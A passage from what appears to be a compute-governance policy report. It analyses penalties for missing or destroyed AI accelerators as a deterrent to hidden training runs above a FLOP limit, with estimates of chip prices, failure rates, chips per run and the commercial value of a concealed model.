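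False penalties can also weaken deterrence, because they punish people who obey the rules. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, allow for this in a scheme for checking outsourced training. The company doing the training puts down a deposit and forfeits some of it if it fails a random audit. Honest work sometimes fails too, because different chips give slightly different results. Cheating doesn't pay if the forfeit is larger than

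[S + (1 − p)G] ÷ (p − e) − R

where S is what the company saves by cheating, G is its private gain if nobody notices, R is the fee for the job, p is the chance that the audit catches a cheat, and e is the chance that it rejects honest work. Take S = $1 million, G = $4 million, R = $3 million and p = 20%. At the error rate of 0.5% that Su and colleagues use, the forfeit must exceed $18.5 million. At an error rate of 10% it must exceed $39 million, and at 20% no forfeit is large enough.

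The missing-chip penalty mostly avoids this problem. Every operator pays for its ordinary breakdowns, but one that also destroys N chips to hide a violation still pays an extra N × m. The penalty works like a tax on owning chips. Operators would press hard for exemptions from a tax this large, and its effect would depend partly on the details of those exemptions.

The simplest is a failure allowance, a number of lost chips that the verifier accepts without penalty. If 1,000 failures a year are normal and chips fail independently, an allowance of 1,100 would cover an honest operator in nearly every year. In the worst case, a dishonest operator has no real failures and uses the whole allowance to destroy chips. For a run on 20,000 chips, raising m from $160,000 to about $169,000 would make up for this. For a run on 2,000 chips, m would have to be about $4.4 million. A run on 1,100 chips or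 fewer would incur no penalty, however large m was.

Charging only for chips that the operator doesn't hand over would cost honest operators much less. If they could produce all but 10 of their 1,000 failed chips, they would pay $1.6 million instead of $160 million. But the charge wouldn't cover chips that are present but unreadable, unless an examiner could recover the record or work out why the chip failed. In *Crime and Punishment in Taxation*, Raskolnikov argues that when the same penalty applies to several kinds of tax evasion, rational taxpayers choose the kind that is hardest to find, and proposes a self-adjusting penalty in response. Similarly, if there were no charge for dead chips that were handed over, operators with something to hide would disable chips and hand them over. A sensible compromise might be to charge for every absent chip, but for unreadable chips only when there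 are more of them than breakdowns can explain.

In certified destruction, an inspector reads the chip's record, watches its disposal and removes it from the registry, and the operator pays no penalty. This works well for old chips that still function, but not for a chip that has already failed, because its record can no longer be read. If the verifier read that record 30 days before the chip failed, though, at most 30 days of work are unaccounted for, so the penalty could depend on the time since the last reading.

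A rebate might be better than any of these. The regulator would charge the full $160,000 for every missing or unreadable chip and pay each operator $1,600 a year for every chip on the registry. An operator with the normal 1% failure rate would break even, but destroying one more chip would still cost it the full amount. Small runs would no longer go unpenalized, as they do under an allowance. However, the rebate would have to roughly match the penalties for normal failures, and it wouldn't protect operators from rare disasters. An operator that lost 5,000 chips in an accidental fire would owe $800 million. It could buy insurance, but the policy would also pay a dishonest operator that deceived the insurer.

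### Operators who cannot pay

A penalty deters only up to the amount an operator can pay. Suppose that after destroying 20,000 chips a company has $1 billion in other assets, and it can't borrow against the new model without revealing it. Even if the company is certain to lose the whole $1 billion, it still expects a profit of $2.7 billion from the hidden run, and raising m or F makes no difference. Destroying the chips also reduces the fine the company can pay, since they may have been its most valuable property.

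*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) treats the choice between fines and imprisonment as a basic question of enforcement. Economists usually prefer to fine offenders as much as they can pay before adding prison, because prisons are expensive. For companies, adding prison means making executives personally liable. An executive might make $20 million from a hidden run, keep the money even if convicted, and face a 10% chance of conviction. By Becker's rule, removing that gain would take a penalty equivalent to $200 million. Few people could pay that much, but many would see a long prison sentence as at least as bad.

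Courts should not imprison people just because a chip is missing. They would want proof that an executive knew about the run, and destroying the chips is meant to prevent them from getting it. Having a named officer sign the chip inventory may be more practical, since a false inventory is easier to prove than a hidden run. Personal liability could also make guilty employees less willing to talk, which would lower p₁. Immunity for the first person to come forward would reduce this risk.

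A ban on buying chips can penalize an operator that has no cash. Suppose a company expects to buy 50,000 chips a year and earn a $10,000 profit on each. At an 8% annual discount rate, a five-year ban would cost it about $2 billion, which is less than the $3.2 billion needed in the middle case. A ban does most to deter companies that expect to grow, and little to deter one that got all it wanted from a single run. It can also hurt the public. Sen and colleagues, whose penalty includes forcing the offender out of the market, find that removing a competitor lets the remaining firm charge monopoly prices.

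Refundable deposits avoid the problem of collecting penalties, because the regulator already holds the money. If operators deposited $160,000 for each chip and their cost of capital was 8% a year, the deposit would cost them $12,800 per chip each year, or about a third of the chip's assumed price of $40,000. For 100,000 chips that is $1.28 billion a year, eight times what the honest operator would pay in penalties for breakdowns. If the regulator paid 4% interest on the deposit, the annual cost would fall to $6,400 per chip.

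A deposit on every chip is more than the formula requires. The total penalty needed is $4 billion minus the value of the chips destroyed, so it never exceeds $4 billion. A single $4 billion deposit for the operator's whole stock would be enough, however many chips were destroyed. At 8%, it would cost $320 million a year, or $3,200 per chip for an owner of 100,000.

The same approach would not work for a small operator. A company with 5,000 chips could do the year-long run described above, so in theory it should deposit nearly as much as the large operator. That would cost it over $60,000 per chip each year, which is more than the chips are worth. Regulators would probably have to supervise small operators more closely instead, for instance by reading their chips more often. Of these penalties, only the loss of access to chips and a deposit held abroad might do much to deter a state.

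### Presuming the worst and rewarding confession

The penalties calculated so far are meant to deter an operator that plans the whole scheme in advance. They are too small to stop an operator that has already done the run from destroying its chips. Suppose inspectors would certainly prove the run if they could read the chips. An operator that lets them read the chips, or that confesses, loses $10 billion: a model worth $5 billion and a $5 billion fine. An operator that destroys 20,000 chips, with m at $160,000, loses $4 billion on the chips and has a 10% chance of losing the $10 billion as well. Its expected loss is $5 billion, half the cost of confessing.

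This matters because operators don't always plan ahead. Managers might discover a run that their staff carried out without permission, or the model might turn out to be worth more than expected. So concealment should never cost less than confession, which in this example requires a missing-chip penalty of $410,000. Raising the penalty further would have no effect, because the operator would then choose to let the inspectors in. Sanchirico argues more generally that punishing concealment can't make an offence cost more than the penalty for the offence itself.

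The regulator could also make confession cheaper. If an operator paid no fine after giving up the model, confessing would cost it $5 billion, the same as concealment. The run would still not be worth doing, because the operator would lose everything it had gained. Sanchirico attributes the general idea to Robert Innes, who proposed that offenders who report themselves should pay slightly less than they would expect to lose by hiding.

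Sanchirico objects that no single discount suits all offenders, because they differ in how well they can hide and the regulator can't see this. Sanchirico also argues that offenders may confess to something small to draw attention away from something larger, and that this could explain why violations disclosed under a US environmental self-reporting programme were mostly minor. A regulator could limit both problems by giving the discount only to operators whose chips were still intact, so that inspectors could check the confession. It should also recover whatever the operator had earned from the model before confessing.

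A stronger rule presumes that missing chips were used for forbidden work unless the operator can show otherwise, so the operator loses when neither side can prove how they were used. US courts already use such presumptions. In the Morgan Stanley case, the judge first required the bank to prove that it had not helped with the fraud. When the bank kept stonewalling, the judge told the jury to accept as fact that it had helped.

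The presumption removes the benefit of destroying chips only if it has all the same consequences as proof of an unauthorized run. An operator that pays F but keeps a secret model worth $5 billion is still better off than one that confesses and gives up the model. If the verifier can't find the model, the fine has to include the model's estimated value. This also solves the problem of runs that use few chips, because the fine no longer depends on how many chips are missing.

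Sanchirico argues that presumptions are a weak deterrent to concealment because they only raise the chance of a penalty that the offender would have faced anyway. In one of Sanchirico's examples, raising the chance of a $500,000 penalty from 50% to 90% adds only $200,000 to the expected penalty. The same weakness would appear here if tribunals applied the presumption inconsistently. Suppose an operator that destroyed its chips had a 60% chance of losing the full $10 billion. Its expected loss, including $800 million for the chips, would be $6.8 billion, so destruction would still be cheaper than inspection. Combining the presumption with a penalty of $160,000 per missing chip would raise the expected loss to $10 billion and remove the advantage.

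The presumption is very harsh on an honest operator that suffers a disaster. If an operator had a 0.5% chance each year of an accident it couldn't explain, a $10 billion penalty would cost it $50 million a year on average, and might bankrupt it if the accident happened. Tribunals might be reluctant to impose that penalty on a company that could well be innocent, much as Becker's juries may refuse to convict.

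One way to limit the harm is to presume only as much computation as the missing chips could have done since the verifier last read them. For 20,000 H100s last read 74 days ago, this is about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a very large run. For 1,000 broken chips last read a year ago, it is about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so ordinary breakdowns could trigger the presumption. If the verifier had read those chips within the past 30 days, the figure would be at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. Reading every chip monthly is probably practical only if the chips send their records to a server.

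## Market and engineering data: chip prices, chips per training run and ordinary failures

The examples so far have mostly used a chip worth $40,000 that runs at full speed. Market prices give a better estimate of a chip's value, and reports from large clusters show how many chips a real run needs. These reports also give a rough upper limit on how many chips an honest operator loses in a year. A verifier needs that limit before it can call a loss suspicious.

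### What an accelerator costs

In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, or about $31,250 each, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. List prices have stayed close to that. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) gives a price of $25,000 to $35,000 for a single H100 on 20 July 2026, and GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of $25,000 to $40,000 for April. Both companies rent out chips, so they have some reason to make buying look expensive.

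Prices vary partly because the chip comes in different versions. Fluence's *NVIDIA H100 Deep Dive* puts the card that plugs into an ordinary server at $25,000 to $30,000, and the version built for large clusters at $35,000 to $40,000. It also puts a complete NVIDIA server with eight H100s at $400,000 or more, which is at least $50,000 per chip. An operator that lost whole servers would therefore lose well over the price of the chips.

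The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the NVIDIA chip generation after the H100's. *The Architecture of the Future*, from the investor newsletter Temple 8, gives a price of $40,000 for a B200 bought in late 2025. It forecasts an increase during 2026 because memory was getting more expensive, so the current price may well be higher.

Rents have moved much more than list prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual deals stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The contract price and the index are different measures, but the rise of about 61% from $1.70 to $2.74 is consistent with a Chinese-language newspaper report, 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), that H100 rents rose by nearly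 60% in a year. Newer chips cost far more to rent. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives implied hourly prices on 28 November of $9.52 for a B200 and $10.85 for the later B300.

A regulator tying a penalty to market prices would have to choose carefully among these measures. In the same October week that deals averaged $2.74, the median advertised rent was $3.53, or 29% more. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one way to get a single figure, by taking a weighted average of quotes from cloud companies, marketplaces and brokers and combining it with surveys of contract prices. If the missing-chip penalty is a fixed total minus the chip's value, an index built on advertised rents would overstate that value and make the penalty too small.

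### From price to residual value

The price of a replacement equals k, the residual value, only if the operator can get the replacement at once. If it has to wait, it also loses what the chip would have earned in the meantime:

k ≈ price of an equivalent chip + net earnings lost while waiting for it

Suppose an H100 rents for $2.74 an hour and costs an assumed $0.75 an hour to run, including power, space and staff. A chip that is always rented out then earns about $17,400 a year after these costs. GMI Cloud reports a wait of 6 to 12 months for new H100s, which would add $8,700 to $17,400 to k. Fluence reports 2 to 3 weeks, which would add about $1,000 at most. It's hard to say which is closer to the truth, and an order for eight chips probably arrives much sooner than an order for 20,000.

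An operator could limit the loss by renting other chips while it waited, but only if some were available. SemiAnalysis found that in early 2026 on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU (the usual name for NVIDIA's accelerators). Scarcity therefore raises k through both the price and the wait.

Used accelerators are mostly sold privately, so rents are also the best public guide to what an older chip is worth. With the same running cost of $0.75 an hour and a discount rate of 8%, the future earnings of an H100 with two years of work left are worth about $15,000 at the October 2025 rent of $1.70, and about $31,000 at $2.74. The 61% rise in rent has doubled k because the running cost stays the same. For an operator with 29,000 such chips, the cost of destroying them would have risen from about $430 million to $900 million in a year, without any change in the law.

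This calculation assumes that the rent stays the same for two years, but there are reasons to doubt that. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of servers. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* on 30 November that SpaceX, which owns very large AI data centres, had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Parekh adds that new limits on Chinese companies' access to chips could free more chips for American customers in the short term. Some analysts cited by 星島日報 think that the rise in H100 rents reflects tight credit. If so, k could fall when borrowing gets easier, even if demand for AI stays the same.

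*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, plunged. Companies can't keep paying more for chips and getting less for their output forever, which is another reason not to base a penalty meant to last several years on today's rents.

### How long a chip keeps its value

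The simplest model of ageing is straight-line depreciation, in which a chip loses the same amount of value every day. If a chip costs $31,250 and lasts four years, a 100-day run uses up about 7% of its value, or about $2,100. If the operator destroys the chip at the end of the run, it also loses the remaining $29,000, which makes the hardware cost of the run about fifteen times as high.

Under straight-line depreciation this multiple is simply the life the chip had left when the run began, divided by the length of the run.

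| Age of chip at start of a 100-day run | Value left at the end of the run | Hardware cost with destruction, as a multiple of cost without |
|---|---|---|
| New | $29,100 | 15 |
| 1 year | $21,300 | 11 |
| 2 years | $13,500 | 7 |
| 3 years | $5,700 | 4 |
| 100 days before retirement | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the operator loses only chips it was about to discard, so the penalty for missing chips has to provide all the deterrence.

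How fast real chips move down this table is in dispute. Each company estimates its servers' accounting life, the number of years over which it spreads their cost, and these estimates differ. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years, while Amazon shortened its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five. A six-year life would raise the multiple for a new chip from 15 to 22. But an accounting life does not show what anyone would pay for the chip.

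Long rental contracts are better evidence, since both sides have money at stake. *Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), compared what customers pay for a megawatt of AI computing under contracts of different lengths. Contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million a year per megawatt. Five-year contracts bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million, a quarter to just under half as much. If the whole difference came from expected declines in rent, the market would be expecting rents to fall by roughly 30% to 55% a year. A chip whose value fell at that rate would lose 9% to 20% of it in 100 days, and destroying the chip would multiply the hardware cost of the run by 5 to 11 instead of 15. However, owners must be accepting some of the discount in exchange for a guaranteed income, so the expected fall is probably slower.

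Lenders do not seem to put much trust in resale values either. *How the GPU Became Collateral*, by the venture capital firm Wing, describes loans to one borrower that were backed by the same kind of chip but had interest rates that differed by 3.25 percentage points. Wing attributes the difference to lenders pricing the customer's reliability and the contract's length, and paying little attention to what the GPUs would sell for. Borrowing also affects the operator's decision, because if lenders paid for most of the chips and can't recover the money from the operator's other assets, they bear part of k when the chips are destroyed.

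For the H100, however, a four-year depreciation schedule would have badly underestimated what the owner stood to lose. An H100 bought for $31,250 three years ago would now have a book value of $7,800, but rented out at $2.74 an hour it brings in up to $24,000 a year before running costs.

The investor Tunguz nevertheless sees the widening gap in rent between the B200 and the H200, an improved H100, as a sign that the older chip is losing value. The gap shrank to $0.28 an hour in November 2025 and then widened to $1.80 during 2026. But this is depreciation only relative to the B200. The H200's dollar value, which is what matters to an operator deciding whether to destroy chips, can still rise in a shortage.

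Relative performance matters where space or power is short. Temple 8 lists the B200's output as about four times the H100's when running language models, though the B200 figure uses a less precise number format. A data centre that cannot get more electricity may want to remove working H100s to make room for B200s. Those H100s are then worth only what someone elsewhere will pay, minus the cost of moving them. So a regulator can't infer k from a chip's age alone, and the safest assumption for setting penalties is that some operators will have chips worth little to them.

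### How many chips a run needs

The number of chips in a run is

chips = total FLOP ÷ (speed of one chip × utilisation × time)

where utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the run achieves on average. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 100 days is 8.64 million seconds. At 40% utilisation, each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2,900 of them.

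The same calculation for B200s uses NVIDIA's specifications, which put the B200 at about 2.25 times the H100's speed at the 16-bit precision common in training. The table lists new H100s at $31,250 each and new B200s at $40,000.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Price | B200s for 100 days | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | $9 million | 130 | $5 million |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | $90 million | 1,300 | $51 million |
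| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | $900 million | 13,000 | $510 million |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | $9 billion | 130,000 | $5.1 billion |

Destroying the B200s would cost the operator a little over half as much, even though each chip is more expensive, because the price of a given amount of computation has fallen. If this continues, breaking a limit fixed in FLOP and hiding the violation will cost less with every generation of chips, and regulators would have to recalculate the missing-chip penalty each time.

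The first row covers a strict limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it estimates that two existing models exceed that: DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, at about 4 × 10²⁴, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10²⁴. A run the size of gpt-oss-120B's would need about 1,400 H100s, worth $45 million, which many companies could afford to lose.

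Utilisation is the least certain term. It has to include the time when chips stand idle because of faults, which is considerable on large clusters. In ordinary training all the chips work in step, so a fault in one stops the rest. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that Meta had a failure every 18 minutes with that many GPUs, and restarting took up to 10 minutes, which left only 44% of the time for training. Their new method divides the chips into groups and restarts only the group with the fault, which raised the share to 80%. If the chips reach 50% of their top speed while training, overall utilisation would be 22% with the old method and 40% with the new one, so better recovery from faults would nearly halve the number of chips a run needs.

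The number format also affects how many chips a run needs. The draft agreement bases its cost estimates on B200s using 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, and if 8-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 16-bit, a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 5,100 B200s. These would cost about $206 million, less than a quarter of the H100 figure in the table. Since the missing-chip penalty has to deter the run that uses the fewest chips, a regulator should base it on the most efficient training it thinks possible, not on typical training.

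Shavit's table is based on chips running at full speed. At that speed, a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs 4,030 H100s for a year or 20,000 for 74 days. At 40% utilisation, it needs about 10,000 or 50,000. In the earlier example, the chips and the missing-chip penalty together had to cost the operator $4 billion. For the year-long run, that is about $1 million per chip at full speed and $400,000 at 40%. A penalty based on 40% would be too low if the operator achieved 60%.

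A longer run needs fewer chips. With H100s at 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 58,000 chips for 50 days, 29,000 for 100 days or 7,900 for a year. The chips also lose value during the run. On a four-year straight-line schedule, the 29,000 chips would still be worth about $840 million after 100 days, and the 7,900 would be worth about $186 million after a year. Waiting nine more months for the model would therefore cut the cost of destroying the chips by more than three quarters.

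Developers rarely publish the size of their largest runs, so estimates for 2026 have to start from cluster sizes. Salpekar and colleagues put recent frontier training at 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs. If these were H100s working for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they would complete 3.5 × 10²⁶ to 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the 2025 price they would be worth $3.1 billion to $6.3 billion. The same number of B200s would complete about 8 × 10²⁶ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP and be worth about $4 billion to $8 billion.

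Estimating from the size of the model gives a lower figure. The largest models that Salpekar and colleagues consider use 900 billion parameters (weights) for each token they process. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training on an assumed 20 trillion tokens would take 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP). A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do that in about a month. The size of a cluster shows only what its owner could have trained, because the owner may have used it for several smaller runs or for serving customers.

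Destroying the chips used for a frontier training run would cost billions of dollars, and few companies could do that without their shareholders noticing. For a run near the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, it would cost under $100 million even if the chips were new, and possibly much less.

### Ordinary failures

Large clusters break down often, but most breakdowns do not destroy a chip. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 H100s and attributed about 59% of them to GPU problems. Over a year, that rate would mean roughly one GPU-related interruption for every ten chips. However, the paper counted interruptions, not destroyed chips, and a chip that stops a run may work again after a restart.

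Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures, from a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Of the 678 interruptions in their table, 214 (32%) came from the GPUs: 155 from their main memory, 50 from faulty computation, and 9 from their smaller internal memory or their cooling and sensors. Another 122 involved devices on the servers' internal connections, and an unstated share of those devices were GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, as is usual for H100s, the 214 GPU interruptions correspond to about 3.3 per 100 GPUs a year.

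That is a rough ceiling on the number of GPUs that died during training, because a chip that dies during a synchronous run will normally stop it. The true number is probably much lower, since one bad machine can cause many interruptions. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to seven machines. But the ceiling may be higher in bigger clusters. One failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs is nearly three times the rate per chip on the 32,000 GPUs. If GPUs caused the same proportion of these failures, they would cause about 9 a year for every 100 GPUs.

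*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Errors on the links between GPUs occurred every 6.9 hours on average, which works out to about 3,000 over the whole period. A reset or a reboot clears these errors. A reboot also clears the fault that Cui and colleagues found most troublesome, which occurs in a small processor that manages the GPU, although one such incident kept a machine out of service for 23 hours. Staff replaced GPUs that repeatedly ran out of spare memory rows to use in place of faulty ones.

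Cui and colleagues also estimate that operators would need 5% to 20% more machines to work around failures. These spare machines cover for others that are down for minutes or hours, so the estimate is not a rate of loss. The average machine in the study was available 99.5% of the time.

The two studies disagree about what fails most. Memory was the leading cause of interruptions at Meta, whereas Cui and colleagues found it more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU. The Meta study counted interruptions to one enormous job. Cui and colleagues' Illinois study counted logged errors across many small jobs, and most of its results come from chips older than the H100. Which part fails matters to a verifier because a chip with faulty working memory might still hold a readable usage record in permanent storage. Neither study could test this, since their chips kept no such records.

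IBM reported the highest failure rate, with hardware failures of 2% to 5% a month in its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). This rate covers hardware in general, so it does not mean that a quarter or more of the GPUs failed each year. But many of the failures required repair by the vendor. If a chip leaves the building for repair, or the vendor replaces it, the registry has to record the change. Otherwise verifiers would constantly find honest operators with missing chips. Ideally the vendor would read a chip's usage record before repairing or scrapping it.

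None of these sources reports how many chips were permanently lost, but Meta's data give ceilings of about 3% to 10% a year. At those rates, an owner of 100,000 H100s would lose at most about 3,300 to 10,000 chips a year to ordinary faults. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 2,900 chips in 100 days, so a verifier that checked only yearly totals might not notice they were missing. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 29,000 chips in the same time, nearly three times the higher ceiling. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more chips than this owner has, unless it lasted most of a year.

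Monthly counts distinguish deliberate destruction from ordinary failures much better than annual counts do. Among 100,000 chips, ordinary failures would remove about 275 a month at an annual rate of 3.3% and about 830 at 10%, so a sudden loss of 2,900 would stand out. It would stand out less for an owner of a million chips, who could lose as many as 8,300 a month to ordinary failures. A verifier would therefore do better to count losses by site or production batch than across the whole company.

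The main weakness of this comparison is faults that affect many machines at once. A single firmware bug caused a growing number of storage failures in Meta's servers, and one of eight system-wide outages at Illinois followed a tornado that disturbed the power supply. Neither study describes an event that destroyed thousands of GPUs, but both are too small to show how often such events happen. An accident that affects one large site in a thousand each year would probably not appear in either.

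A verifier could collect the missing data itself if operators had to report every dead chip for a year or two before any penalties began. From the reports, and by examining a sample of the chips, it would learn how many chips fail permanently and how many of those still hold a readable record. Operators would have a reason to exaggerate their losses to get a larger allowance later, so the verifier should count only the dead chips they could hand over.

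## Business data: what a hidden training run is worth

The earlier examples assumed that a hidden run was worth $5 billion to the operator. Nobody publishes the value of a single training run, let alone a forbidden one, so V can be estimated only indirectly, starting from what developers pay for runs, what a better model adds to their sales, or how long rivals take to catch up.

### What developers pay for a run

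A developer that pays for a run presumably expects to at least recover its money, so the cost is a lower bound on the gross gain. But the cost is a weak guide to V, the gain left after the running cost, because a run that only breaks even has a V of about zero.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert the size of a run into money by pricing the chip time at market rents:

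cost = total FLOP ÷ (speed of one chip × utilisation × 3,600) × hourly rent

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s takes 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and costs about $190 million at $2.74 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for the main part of training and rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, which puts the cost of the same run between about $120 million and $560 million.

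The largest real runs cost somewhat more. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of a training run over time, using Epoch AI's database. By July 2026 the record was hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. Epoch AI also reports that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, which would have raised the record about 65-fold over the same period. Either growth has slowed or the database is missing some expensive recent runs, and both seem plausible given how little developers disclose.

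The final run is also a small part of what a model costs to develop. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only 9.6% going to the final runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that never came out. The final runs' share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation performed than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

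More recent spending points to a similar cost per run. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026). Epoch AI estimates that half of OpenAI's computing power went to research in 2025. If Anthropic spent the same share on research, and a tenth of that on final runs, it spent about $500 million on final runs in the quarter.

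The minimum gain that would justify a hidden run depends on when the operator decides to do it. An operator that does all its research in secret has to expect a gain of perhaps ten times the cost of the final run. But one that has already done its experiments lawfully needs to recover only the cost of the final run, so breaking a limit is much cheaper for an established developer than for a newcomer.

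Training cost is also a poor way to rank models by value. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI.

### What a better model adds to sales

*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It had been $1.4 billion in the same quarter of 2025, and had reached $11.6 billion by the second quarter of 2026. These figures show the scale of what leading models earn, but any one training run is worth far less.

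Most of the revenue goes to costs. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter. Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, it made an operating profit of about $2.6 billion (a 15% margin). The revenue also came from several models, and from a sales force and customer contracts that would have existed without the latest model. The value of one run is only the extra profit it brings compared with selling the company's next-best model.

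The $5.4 billion growth between the two quarters is a better starting point, but it is still too high because some of it would have come from existing models as more customers adopted them. The profit on the extra sales is also uncertain. If half of the $10 billion spent on compute went to serving customers, about 70% of revenue was left after that cost. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to buy expensive short-term computing to meet demand, so the margin on the last few billion dollars of sales was probably lower. At a 50% margin, the profit on the full $5.4 billion would be $2.7 billion.

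People disagree about how much of that depends on having the best model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slower growth in the third quarter to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's, but mentions claims that seasonal effects were partly responsible. China's six leading AI companies, whose models are mostly some months behind, together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This lag can't explain the whole difference in earnings, because the Chinese companies also sell in a different market.

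However, *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Martindale, 2026) reports that mid-tier models deliver 90% of the capability of the best models at a sixth of the cost. Many customers will not pay six times as much for the remaining 10%. Nolan adds that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters.

### How long a lead lasts

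The value of being first depends on how soon others catch up. The best-documented followers are open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once one of them matches a hidden model, customers can get the same capability for little more than the cost of running the open model.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best open models were an average of three months behind the most capable models on its index of general capability. On the same index, it finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. The gap is longer on tests that are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it at 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity. So three months is probably near the low end of how long a lead lasts in practice.

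Prices fall quickly even before a rival takes the lead. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of a given level of performance has dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) has a slower fall of 5 to 10 times a year, which is 33% to 44% a quarter. If a model's extra income shrank by 47% every quarter, everything it ever earned would come to

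1 + 0.53 + 0.53² + … = 1 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 2.1

times its income in the first quarter. At the slowest of these rates, 33% a quarter, the total would be about three times.

A hidden model's lead could last longer than these figures suggest, because rivals can't train on the answers of a model that only its developer can use. Denain and Wu mention that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on, which it could do because Anthropic sells access.

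A limit on training computation also raises the reward for breaking it if everyone else obeys. All these measurements come from a market without a limit. Under one, lawful developers could not do a larger run, so they could match the hidden model only by training more efficiently. If the hidden run is ten times the limit, and the computation needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year (an assumed rate), they would take about two years to catch up.

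### A three-month lead in money

In this example, a company the size of Anthropic, with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, gets a three-month lead from a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. We assume that the company can sell the model, that the lead raises revenue by 20% while it lasts, and that half of the extra revenue is profit. We also assume that the run costs $190 million and that the company has already paid for the experiments as part of its lawful work.

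The extra revenue is $3.4 billion, a bit under two-thirds of Anthropic's growth in the quarter, and the extra profit is $1.7 billion. If customers leave as soon as rivals catch up, V is about $1.5 billion. If the extra profit instead fades by 47% a quarter, the total is $3.6 billion and V is about $3.4 billion. The 20% is a guess, and the result is roughly proportional to it:

| Extra revenue during the lead | V if the gain ends with the lead | V if the gain fades by 47% a quarter |
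|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.2 billion | $0.7 billion |
| 20% | $1.5 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 40% | $3.2 billion | $7.0 billion |

Using Roodman's rate for the fading is questionable because the rate measures prices, not how long customers stay. Customers who have built their software around one model may stay longer.

### What secrecy takes away

The example assumes that the company can sell the model, but hiding the training run makes that difficult. Customers, rivals and regulators test every important new model, and they are likely to ask where it came from if it is much better than they would expect from its declared training.

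The operator could pass the model off as the product of a lawful run. This preserves most of the income, but only from improvements that a lawful run could plausibly have produced. A hidden model far ahead of anything the rules allow would be the most valuable and the hardest to explain. A verifier could lower V further by requiring a checked training transcript for every model on sale, as Shavit's design does for every hash found on a chip.

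A company can avoid those questions by using the model only internally, most obviously for AI research. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI help build its successors, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. A company with a hidden model could use it to find better training methods, apply them in lawful runs, and sell the resulting products openly.

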